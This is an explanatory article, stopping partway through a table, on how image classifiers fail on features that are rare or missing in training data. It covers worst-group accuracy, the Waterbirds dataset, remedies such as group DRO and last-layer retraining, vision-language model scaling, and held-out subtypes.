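# How image recognition fails on features that are rare or missing in its training data

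## How image classifiers learn and what a dataset can leave out

Image classification is the task of assigning a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "dog", "bicycle" or "pneumonia". Nearly all the programs that do this today are neural networks. An algorithm fits a network's millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to a training set of labelled pictures, so nobody has to write rules for recognising a dog. The finished classifier depends heavily on what those pictures contain. Underrepresented features are visual properties that are rare or absent in the training images but fairly common where people use the system. Classifiers tend to make more mistakes on them, and these mistakes may be hard to notice when overall accuracy is high. The problem affects photographs of household objects, face analysis, medical imaging and driving systems.

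### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. The network is made of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple function to the results, such as replacing every negative value with zero. Early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, while later layers respond to larger patterns such as fur or wheels. Near the end, the network produces a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, which are its internal features for that image. A final layer computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of these features.

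Scores can take any value, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If "dog" scores 2, "fox" 1 and "cat" 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's answer is "dog", and its confidence, the probability it assigns to the label it chose, is 0.67. The probabilities always add up to one, and a plain softmax classifier has no label for "none of these", so even for a photograph of a teapot it would divide all the probability among dog, fox and cat.

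Training adjusts the weights so that the correct labels get higher probabilities. The usual measure of error, cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If the picture in the example does show a dog, the loss is 0.41, and if it shows a cat, 2.41. The algorithm works out for every weight which small change would lower the loss, makes that change, and repeats this over many batches of images. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, state the goal of this standard procedure, known as empirical risk minimisation and here called ordinary training, as finding the weights θ with the lowest average loss over the *n* training images:

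$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Each image *x*, with its label *y*, has a weight of 1/*n* in the average loss. The formula has no term for which features the network should use, so using any feature that separates the labels in the training set will lower the average.

### Why a rare feature has little influence

When training images fall into groups, the average loss over all images is the sum of each group's average loss multiplied by its share of the images. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) write in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* that small groups contribute less to the training objective and so tend to suffer higher loss. Suppose 95% of the images are of a common type and 5% are of a rare type. A change in the weights that lowers the loss on the rare images by 0.1 and raises it on the common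 ones by only 0.01 makes the overall average worse, because 0.05 × 0.1 is less than 0.95 × 0.01. Ordinary training will therefore avoid that change, even though it would help each rare image ten times as much, on average, as it would hurt each common one.

The features a network learns first also affect what it learns later. With cross-entropy loss, each image pushes up the score of its correct label in proportion to one minus the probability the network already gives that label. The push is 0.5 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.01 at 0.99. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) describes how, once the network can confidently label the common images from an easy cue such as the background, those images provide almost no further push to learn what the object itself looks like. Most of the remaining push comes from the few images where the cue fails.

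A large network can memorise these leftover images more easily than it can learn the right feature from them. Sagawa and colleagues point out that such networks can fit every training image perfectly, including the rare ones, and still fail on new images of the rare type. So the rare images' small share of the average is only part of the explanation, and a low training error on a rare group is not evidence that the network will recognise new images from that group.

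For this reason developers judge a classifier on a test set, images held back from training. Imagine one of 1,000 images, of which 950 are of a common type and 50 of a rare type. The classifier gets 98% of the common images right and 40% of the rare ones:

| Type of image | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Rare | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 951 | 95.1% |

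The classifier's average accuracy is 95.1%, but its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 40%. A group is usually a set of images that share a label and another attribute, such as the waterbirds pasted onto land backgrounds in the Waterbirds dataset. Average accuracy can also hide unequal error rates on faces.

Worst-group accuracy covers only groups defined by attributes that someone has thought of and recorded for every test image. It is also noisy for small groups. With 50 images, a measured accuracy of 40% is consistent with a true accuracy between roughly 26% and 54%.

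### When use differs from training

The classifier's accuracy is 95.1% only while common images outnumber rare ones 19 to 1. If the two types become equally frequent, the same classifier's accuracy falls to 69%. This change in the mix of images is an example of distribution shift, which means any difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is used on.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) divides such shifts into two main types. In a subpopulation shift, the same groups occur in different proportions, as in the example just given. In a domain shift, the images come from a new source, such as a hospital or wildlife camera that supplied no training images. Koh and colleagues call the resulting task domain generalization. They acknowledge that the distinction between the two types is not sharp, because a source may appear in training but only very rarely. Usage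 also varies. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) counts an attribute that is entirely missing from training as a subpopulation shift, whereas the *WILDS* definition requires every test group to occur in training.

### Five kinds of gap

Some of the clearest examples of what a dataset leaves out come from ImageNet, the field's standard collection. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the collection held 14,197,122 labelled images in August 2014, sorted into 21,841 categories from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings. "Trained on ImageNet" usually means trained on a smaller set, fixed in 2012 for an annual contest, with 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images.

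The simplest gap is a feature that never appears in the dataset. If every umbrella in the training images is open, the network has no examples from which to learn the shape of a closed one. Yang and colleagues describe this as a feature with zero probability in training and a probability above zero in use. They consider this problem more widespread than the others they list, and harder, because the network must recognise the object from whatever the new version shares with the ones it has seen.

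A feature can also be present but rare. Among ten thousand photographs of cats, a dozen might show hairless cats. Training reduces the average error over all the photographs, and a dozen contribute little to that average, so the classifier typically assigns a lower probability to "cat" when the animal has no fur.

Other features are common in the training data but still mislead the classifier, because they occur only with one label. Cows, for example, usually stand on grass. If every photograph with grass shows a cow, the rule "grass means cow" works for the whole training set but fails for a cow on a beach. A link that holds in the training images but is not part of what the label means is called a spurious correlation, and a decision rule that relies on one is called a shortcut.

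Ordinary testing cannot expose a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates why with a toy dataset of stars and moons. The stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of the picture, the moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons are smaller. At least three rules separate them without error: shape, position, and the number of white pixels. Developers normally create a test set by splitting one collection at random, so the test images repeat the pattern of the training images and all three rules score equally well. Only pictures that break the pattern, such as a star at the top left, can distinguish between the rules. Collecting more images does not help if they repeat the same pattern.

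Missing combinations are the easiest gap to overlook. A dataset may have thousands of images of dogs and thousands of swimming pools, but none of a dog in a swimming pool. Finding this gap requires counting the images of each label in each setting, because separate totals for labels and settings would not reveal it. NICO++, one of the datasets that Yang and colleagues examine, has 60 classes and six attributes, and at least one of the 360 combinations has no images.

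Finally, an object may appear in the pictures under another name or without a usable label. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "laptop" and "notebook", which are separate ImageNet classes although people now use the words interchangeably. A network that classifies a "notebook" picture as "laptop" is penalized for a correct answer. Other objects have no label. One ImageNet photograph labeled "computer mouse" also shows objects from at least 11 other classes, including a printer and a keyboard. These labels are missing because ImageNet's makers searched the web for each category name and asked paid workers to confirm that the named object was in the picture, without offering any alternative label.

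### Coverage and balance

Coverage means whether, and how often, a training set contains a given feature, kind, group or condition. Balance means that the groups make up equal shares of the set. The two are easy to confuse because people often recommend balancing a dataset to make up for what it lacks.

A dataset can be balanced and still lack coverage. ImageNet's evaluation set has exactly 50 images per class, but all the "canoe" images show kayaks, as Kisel and colleagues found, and 34 of the 50 "planetarium" images show the same building in Buenos Aires. Even with equal counts per class, the choice of classes can favor some subjects. Of the 1,000 classes in the contest set, 118 are dog breeds and only three are kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver), according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Conversely, a dataset with 100,000 images of open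 umbrellas and 5,000 of furled ones is far from balanced but covers the furled shape.

Fully balancing a dataset quickly becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) note in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* that the number of groups is the number of labels multiplied by the number of values of each attribute. Two labels and one two-valued attribute make four groups. Two labels and ten such attributes make 2,048, and many of those groups would be nearly impossible to fill.

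A dataset may not need equal shares of each group either. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a simplified mathematical model to calculate the expected accuracy, as an unweighted average over four groups, for different mixes of those groups. Equal shares of 25% gave 92.1%. A tenth of all the mixes they computed reached at least 91.8%, and some of these were substantially unequal. This suggests that balance is not the only good target, but the model assumes that features follow bell curves, which real features may not, and it cannot by itself identify a better mix for a real dataset.

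### Confidence and calibration

A classifier's errors on rare images would do less harm if its confidence also dropped, because a person could then check the doubtful cases. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8. If the model is well calibrated, about 80 of them are correct. Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

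Guo and colleagues considered the neural networks of their time poorly calibrated. Poor calibration is not inherent to neural networks, however, since *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes some later families as both highly accurate and well calibrated.

But calibration error is also an average, so it can hide poor performance on rare images. Suppose the classifier in the worked example gave all 1,000 images a confidence of 0.951. It would be right 95.1% of the time, so its expected calibration error would be zero. Yet on the 50 rare images, it would be 95.1% confident and only 40% correct.

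### Classifying with text instead of a fixed list

Many current systems have no fixed list of labels. Vision-language models train on images together with text. Some can match pictures to descriptions, and newer chat-style models can answer questions about pictures. The best-known matching model is CLIP, which OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021).

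CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. During training, the model receives images with their captions in batches of 32,768 pairs. The algorithm adjusts both networks so that the two lists of a true pair point in similar directions and the lists of mismatched pairs do not.

To classify a photograph, a user writes one short text per class, such as "A photo of a dog" and "A photo of a fox". CLIP converts the texts and the photograph into lists of numbers, measures how similar the photograph is to each text, and uses softmax to turn the similarities into probabilities. The text with the highest probability gives the label. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP has not been trained on the task itself.

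The method makes it easy to add a class, but the results depend on how the class is worded. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine, and the text network cannot distinguish them by that word alone. "Boxer" can likewise mean a dog or an athlete. A longer prompt that names the type of thing often helps.

A zero-shot model has not been trained for the specific task it is given, but it has still learned from a finite collection of pictures and captions. All five gaps can occur in that collection, and they are harder to find because the images aren't sorted into class folders that can be counted. Sarridis and colleagues add that zero-shot use skips the task-specific training in which a developer might have corrected a faulty association, so users get whatever associations the model learned from the web.

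## Waterbirds: when the background stands in for the object

Waterbirds is a set of composite bird pictures in which the background usually matches the bird. Sagawa and colleagues built it to measure how much a classifier relies on the background instead of the bird. The dataset is small and artificial, but they controlled how often the two match and labeled every image by bird type and background. Researchers have since used it to test many remedies for such shortcuts.

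### Building a dataset with a known shortcut

The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, a collection of photographs labelled by species, each with a mask that marks which pixels belong to the bird. Sagawa and colleagues used the masks to cut out each bird and paste it onto a scene from Places, a collection of scenery photographs. The water scenes were oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes were bamboo and broadleaf forests. They labelled seabirds, such as albatrosses and puffins, and waterfowl, such as mallards, "waterbird", and every other species "landbird".

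In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. The four groups have these sizes, as listed by Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*:

| | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |

The counts add up to 4,795, the total that Sagawa and colleagues give, and 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background. Two widely used papers assign the same four counts to the wrong birds, which makes waterbirds look like the larger class. They are *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) and *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). Both contradict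 the original description, which names waterbirds on land as the smallest group, with 56 images.

A rule that ignores the bird and labels every image with a water background "waterbird" and every image with a land background "landbird" correctly classifies 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 training images, or 95.0%. The other 240 images are all misclassified, so the rule's accuracy is zero in both minority groups.

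In the test set, unlike the training set, half of each kind of bird appears on each background, which leaves enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. The background rule would score 50% on this set. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight each group by its share of the training set when they report average test accuracy, which raises the background rule's score back to 95%. Roder and Schweighofer count every test image equally. Average accuracies from the two papers are therefore not comparable, but worst-group accuracies don't depend on the weighting.

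### Why ordinary training settles on the background

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, that had been pretrained on ImageNet. After 300 passes through the training set, it classified every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. When they stopped after a single pass, the average was 93.8% and the worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to the background rule's 95% and 0%. The network seems to have learned to rely on the background first, and the later passes only partly corrected this.

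The rare images contribute little to the average loss, and the loss on the common ones soon stops driving the network to learn about birds. A synthetic example by Idrissi and colleagues shows what then happens to the rare images. They gave a linear classifier one core feature that always indicated the class, one misleading feature that usually did, and 1,200 columns of random noise. The misleading feature had four times the scale of the core feature, so the classifier learned it faster. Under ordinary training, the classifier used the misleading feature for the common examples and memorised the rare ones by their noise. It barely needed the core feature, although that feature alone could have separated almost all the examples. In a photograph, an accidental arrangement of branches could serve as the noise.

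Larger networks can memorise more of their training images. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) that making a model much larger than it needs to be to fit every training image can raise its error on minority groups while its average error falls.

Ordinary training can favor this shortcut because some reliance on the background can improve predictions on data that resemble the training set. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a simplified linear setting, a trade-off between reliance on the spurious feature and test loss. A developer who picks the model with the best average accuracy may therefore pick one that relies on the background.

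Backgrounds are only one source of such cues. Kirichenko and colleagues mention pneumonia detectors that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in X-ray images.

### Features that do belong to the object

Unlike the water in a picture of a duck, an overemphasised feature belongs to the class, but the classifier relies on it too much. Suppose most of the purses in a training set have a buckle. A buckle is good evidence for a purse, and a person would use it too, but a classifier that depends on it may miss a purse that closes with a zip.

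The two faults need different fixes. A bird classifier loses little by ignoring the background, but a purse classifier that ignored buckles would lose useful evidence. It needs enough training images of purses without buckles to learn the strap and overall shape as well.

If texture counts as an overemphasised feature, it shows how reducing a network's reliance on such a feature can lower its accuracy. Skin texture is a real property of elephants, but ImageNet networks tend to follow texture even when the outline shows something else. Kirichenko and colleagues report results on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet followed the shape in 21.4% of cases. A ResNet-50 trained only on restyled images, with the original texture removed, followed the shape in 81.4% of cases, but its accuracy on normal ImageNet pictures was 60.3%,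 compared with 76.0% for the first network. Training on both kinds of image kept accuracy at 74.6% but raised the share of cases in which the network followed the shape only to 34.7%.

### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, changes the goal of training. It computes the average loss separately for each group *g*, which has *n<sub>g</sub>* images, and minimises the largest of these averages:

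$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

A network might have an average loss of 0.05 on landbirds on land, 0.6 on landbirds on water, 1.2 on waterbirds on land and 0.1 on waterbirds on water. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all images, which is low here, at about 0.096 with the group sizes above. Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst group, which is 1.2, and only an improvement on waterbirds on land can lower it.

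In practice, switching between groups at every step makes training unstable. Sagawa and colleagues instead give each group a weight. At each step, the algorithm raises a group's weight according to the group's current loss, then rescales all the weights so they add up to one. It then updates the network, multiplying each image's contribution by its group's weight. Groups with high losses gain influence until the network does better on them.

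At first, group DRO barely worked. Once a large network has memorised the training set, its loss is close to zero in all four groups, which leaves group DRO nothing to improve. Its worst-group accuracy was 76.9% on Waterbirds. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces where the task is to tell blond hair from dark, it was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training. The rare group in CelebA is blond men, who appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

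The remedy was to stop the network from fitting the training set perfectly. A strong penalty on large weights raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 84.6%, and stopping training after one pass through the data instead raised it to 86.0%. Because small groups are easier to memorise, Sagawa and colleagues then added a term *C*/√*n<sub>g</sub>* to the loss of each group, where *n<sub>g</sub>* is the number of training images in the group and *C* is a constant chosen by trial. The term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Combined with the penalty, it raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

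Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, and someone must decide in advance which attribute matters. An imperfect choice can still help. In a test on CelebA, the researchers replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when Group DRO used gender and 37.8% for ordinary training.

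### Balancing the groups

Subsampling is a simpler method that cuts every group down to the size of the smallest and trains on the remaining images. On Waterbirds this leaves 56 images in each of the four groups, or 224 in total, which is less than 5% of the training set. The background then no longer predicts the type of bird. Reweighting keeps all the images but draws from each group equally often, so each image of a waterbird on land is drawn about 62 times as often as each image of a landbird on land.

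Idrissi and colleagues compared subsampling and reweighting with group DRO, trying 50 random combinations of settings for each method and repeating every run five times. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.1% for subsampling, 87.6% for reweighting and 87.1% for group DRO. Differences of this size are within the variation between runs. Subsampling therefore did about as well as the other two methods despite discarding 95% of the data, and the researchers use this result to question the advice to "just collect more data". However, the network had already been trained on ImageNet, so it did not have to learn what a bird looks like from the remaining 224 pictures alone.

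Reweighting can fail because a large network can memorise the minority images it is repeatedly trained on. In the synthetic example, reweighting worked only if training stopped at the right moment. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues also found that subsampling worked in large networks where giving the minority more weight failed.

Both methods need group labels on the training images. Idrissi and colleagues found that the labels matter even more in the validation set, the held-out images a developer uses to compare settings and decide when to stop training. When they made these choices using average validation accuracy instead, as a developer without group labels would have to, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 10.4 points for group subsampling, 14.9 for group DRO and 15.6 for ordinary training across two image and two text datasets.

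### Retraining only the last layer

The methods so far are based on the assumption that ordinary training teaches a network the wrong features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by placing the test birds on a plain grey background. A network trained on the normal Waterbirds set had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% with the original backgrounds and 93.7% on grey. A network trained without any birds on the wrong background scored 38.4% with the original backgrounds and 94% on grey. A network trained on grey backgrounds from the start scored 95.5%, only slightly higher.

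So the networks could recognise the birds nearly as well as if there had been no shortcut. Their errors came from the last layer, which gave the background features too much weight.

That suggests a cheap repair, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on all the training images.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take a small held-out set with equally many images from each group, in which the background says nothing about the bird.
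4. Fit a new last layer to the frozen features of these images, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.

They repeated the last two steps ten times with different balanced samples and averaged the weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. The method needs group labels only for the held-out set.

The table gives the Waterbirds results that Kirichenko and colleagues collected. It includes *Just Train Twice* (2021), a method that trains one network briefly, uses the images that network misclassifies as a guess at which are rare, and trains a second network with those images repeated many times in the training set.

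| Method | Group labels on training images | Group labels on validation images | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | No | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| *Just Train Twice* | No | To choose settings | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | To choose settings | 89.1% | not given |
| Group DRO | Yes | To choose settings | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | No | To fit the layer and choose settings | 92.9% | 94.2% |

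The gains look smaller against a stronger baseline. Idrissi and colleagues tuned ordinary training as thoroughly as the competing methods, using group labels to choose the best settings. It reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 85.6% for *Just Train Twice*.

It is also unclear how much the networks learn about the birds themselves. *ExMap* (2024) repeated the test with the backgrounds removed and reported that an ordinary network's average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 44.2%. Retraining the last layer raised this only to 64.7%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 94% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported. Differences in how the two teams trained their networks or removed the backgrounds might matter, because an empty background is itself an unusual input and a network may treat it as evidence for one of the labels.

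Pretraining on ImageNet may also have supplied much of the knowledge. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks without pretraining on images that showed an easy handwritten digit above a harder picture, which was another digit, a piece of clothing, or a car or truck. The top digit matched the label in 95%, 99% or all of the training images. When it always matched, the networks relied on it and misclassified every image in the worst group, where the digit conflicted with the label. A new last layer could still recover the harder feature when the lower picture was a digit or clothing. With cars and trucks, it worked well only if the top digit didn't match the label in at least a few training images.

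Networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, which then can't use them, as Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. They fitted the new classifier to features from all the layers and report significant improvements in worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets.

### When the rare combinations are missing altogether

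Group DRO, reweighting and last-layer retraining change how much the rare images count. None of them can create such images. Roder and Schweighofer measured the difference by training on Waterbirds with and without the 240 minority images:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy with minority images | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |

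Without minority images, both remedies did worse than ordinary training. The networks may still have learned something about the birds, since the one from which Kirichenko and colleagues recovered 94% accuracy on grey backgrounds had never seen a minority image either. But fitting a last layer that uses this information requires images in which the bird and background don't match.

Roder and Schweighofer make those images artificially. They train a small network to separate bird from background, using 287 pictures in which people had marked the patches that contain the bird. A second program fills the hole left by each bird. They then paste the birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds and train the classifier on the results. Without any real minority images in training, the classifier reached a worst-group accuracy of about 92%.

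The method uses the same cut-and-paste operation that produced Waterbirds, so the test images suit it unusually well. It also requires a developer to know that the background is the problem. Under those conditions, though, 287 roughly marked pictures helped far more than reweighting did.

### Classifying by generating

A different approach needs no group labels. The generative classifiers that Li and colleagues tested in 2025 learn how probable an image is given each label, rather than the probability of each label given the image. They then pick the label that makes the image most probable.

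Some image classifiers use diffusion models, the kind of network many image generators use. During training, the program adds random noise to a picture and the network learns to estimate the noise, with the correct label as a hint. To classify a new picture, the program adds noise to it and runs the network once with the hint "waterbird" and once with "landbird". It repeats this with several samples of noise and chooses the label that gave the smaller average error. The network must estimate the noise in every part of the picture, so if it learned only the background, it would still do badly where the bird is.

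On Waterbirds, the generative classifier reached 79.4% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 32.2% for ordinary training. On CelebA, the figures were 69.4% and 50.5%. Li and colleagues trained every network from scratch and chose settings by accuracy on data like the training set, without using group labels. These choices explain why their baselines are so low, and why last-layer retraining, which without group labels could balance only the two labels and not the four groups, reached 31.6% on Waterbirds.

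The generative classifier's advantage on CelebA is small, since the best alternative, balancing the labels, gave 68.9%. Its advantage on Waterbirds is large, but its average accuracy was also higher, at 96.8% against 88.8%, and Li and colleagues found that its worst-group accuracy was about as high as its overall accuracy would predict. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning better from a small dataset rather than from resisting shortcuts. Its worst-group accuracy of 79.4% on Waterbirds is also well below what pretrained networks achieve with a few group labels.

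### Two shortcuts at once

Real photographs usually contain several misleading cues. UrbanCars, a dataset of composite pictures, has two misleading cues, the background and a second object such as a traffic light or a cow. The task is to tell urban cars from country cars, and both cues usually match the car. The two kinds of car, two backgrounds and two kinds of object combine to make eight groups.

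*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that a network with ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on images like those it was trained on, but only 20.0% in the worst group. One correct cue was usually enough for the network to classify an image correctly. Accuracy dropped by 8.3 points when only the background was wrong and by 10.1 points when only the object was wrong. When both were wrong, it dropped by 61.4 points, more than three times the sum of the other two drops.

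Reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. In *ExMap*, retraining the last layer to rely less on the background cut the background gap from 8.2 points to 0.3 but widened the gap for the second object from 14.2 to 29.2. Retraining it to rely less on the object had the reverse effect. Correcting for both reduced every gap, but that requires group labels for both attributes. The best method in *Peel, Don't Whack* reached 94.1% in the worst group, so the problem is solvable on this dataset, but developers will rarely know how many shortcuts a real collection of photographs contains.

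### Does scale remove the shortcut?

The networks above all learned from a dataset with a built-in shortcut. Vision-language models train on far more varied pictures from the web, which may include more ducks on land, but they also make many errors on Waterbirds. Roder and Schweighofer tested three large pretrained models without training them on the dataset. In the worst group, CLIP got 31.5% right and SAM 3, a recent model for finding objects in images, got 38.0%. Qwen3-VL, a chat-style model, got 70.6% when instructed to ignore the background. Some of these errors may have nothing to do with the background, because a model that doesn't know which species count as waterbirds would also make them.

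In July 2026, Sarridis and colleagues published a much broader test of 194 public vision-language models, ranging from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. They tested the models zero-shot on ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars. For UrbanCars, the text prompts named types of car, such as "sedan" or "pickup", because the words "urban" and "country" could have pointed the models to the background.

They first computed Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and run from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order):

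| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models tend to be more accurate on ImageNet, but model size does not predict worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Training data size correlates moderately with accuracy on both benchmarks. ImageNet accuracy is also a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Three models that scored between 83.0% and 85.0% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

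Results by group suggest why model size stops helping. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and object both matched the car, and 0.16 when both conflicted with it. Sarridis and colleagues conclude that larger models make better use of context, which helps only when the context is right.

These correlations cannot show causation because the models differ in many ways at once. For a more controlled test, Sarridis and colleagues picked out 11 sets of models that share a family, training data, image resolution and patch size (the size of the squares into which a model divides an image), and differ only in network size. Within these sets, they compared a smaller model with a larger one 26 times. On average, the larger model scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, but 0.6 lower on CelebA and 4.2 lower on UrbanCars.

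Although the larger model scored 4.2 points lower on average, it did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, so a loss was about as likely as a gain. The scores listed by Sarridis and colleagues also differ by model family. In the nine comparisons among SigLIP and SigLIP 2 models, all trained on the same Google dataset, the larger model lost 14.9 points on average. In the other 17, it gained about 1.5. These results suggest that making a model larger has an unpredictable effect on its UrbanCars score, but they don't show that size does harm in general.

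Patch size had a more consistent effect. Increasing patch width from 16 to 32 pixels lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars in six of seven matched pairs, with an average drop of 6.8 points across all seven.

The largest difference in the study is between training datasets. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated set of about two billion image-text pairs, averaged 78.7% in the worst UrbanCars group, while models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, an unfiltered set of similar size, averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap of about 25 points to curation alone, but the comparison is not controlled because the two averages come from different models. Other pairs of datasets in the results show no such gap. For example, models averaged 62.0% whether they were trained on the unfiltered CommonPool-1B or on DataComp-1B, a filtered selection from the same source. Sarridis and colleagues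 also compared seven groups of models in which the family, resolution and patch size stayed the same and the training set changed. In these groups, models trained on larger and curated datasets tended to do better, though the benefit varied with the model. This is firmer evidence that the data matter.

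## New kinds of a known category: errors made with high confidence

Waterbirds tests classifiers on familiar kinds of bird in unfamiliar places. A classifier can also fail when an object of a new kind appears in an ordinary setting, as when a network that learned "dog" from poodles and terriers has to label a Dalmatian. The correct answer is still "dog", one of the labels it learned. The same problem arises in wildlife surveys when a new species from a known family turns up, and in medical classification when a diagnosis covers unlabelled subtypes of disease.

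In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) ran an early test on new kinds of a known category. They refitted the last layers of networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes to predict 25 broad types, such as "bird" and "footwear", then tested them on kinds that belong to those types but appear only in the full ImageNet collection. The networks were noticeably less accurate on these kinds than on those in the training set.

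### Holding kinds back

*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) is a more controlled version. ImageNet's labels already record the kind of each object, so *BREEDS* groups similar classes into broad categories and randomly splits the kinds in each category into two halves. A network is trained on one half, using only the broad labels, and tested on the other. Both halves come from the same collection, so a new camera or a new way of gathering pictures cannot explain a drop in accuracy.

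The grouping took manual work. WordNet groups ImageNet's categories by meaning and files umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings". Santurkar and colleagues rearranged it by appearance and made four tasks from the result. One of them, Living-17, has 17 categories of living things, each with two kinds for training and two for testing:

| Category | Kinds in training | Kinds held back |
|---|---|---|
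| Bear | sloth bear, American black bear | polar bear, brown bear |
| Ape | gibbon, orangutan | gorilla, chimpanzee |
| Domestic cat | tiger cat, Egyptian cat | Persian cat, Siamese cat |
| Parrot | macaw, lorikeet | African grey, sulphur-crested cockatoo |

A ResNet-50 scored 92.4% on new pictures of the kinds it had trained on and 58.2% on pictures of kinds it had not. On Non-living-26, a similar task with man-made objects and a few vegetables, the scores were 88.1% and 41.8%.

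To check that the task was fair, the researchers showed paid workers example pictures from two unnamed categories and asked them to sort more pictures into the two groups. The workers did almost as well on kinds left out of the examples as on the others. The best network did better than the workers on familiar kinds but worse on new ones. The comparison favours people somewhat, because workers already know about gorillas even when the word "ape" is hidden.

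Training methods meant to make networks more robust helped little. Hiding random blocks of each training picture, for example, changed accuracy on the held-back kinds by only a point or two. Training on restyled pictures, which makes networks rely less on texture, lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on the held-back kinds of Living-17 from 58.2% to 44.0%. This may be because different kinds of the same animal share textures such as fur or scales.

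### Accuracy falls much further than confidence

A drop in accuracy would be easier to manage if confidence dropped with it. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, measured both on five datasets:

| Dataset | Broad categories | Kinds seen in training | Unseen kinds | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
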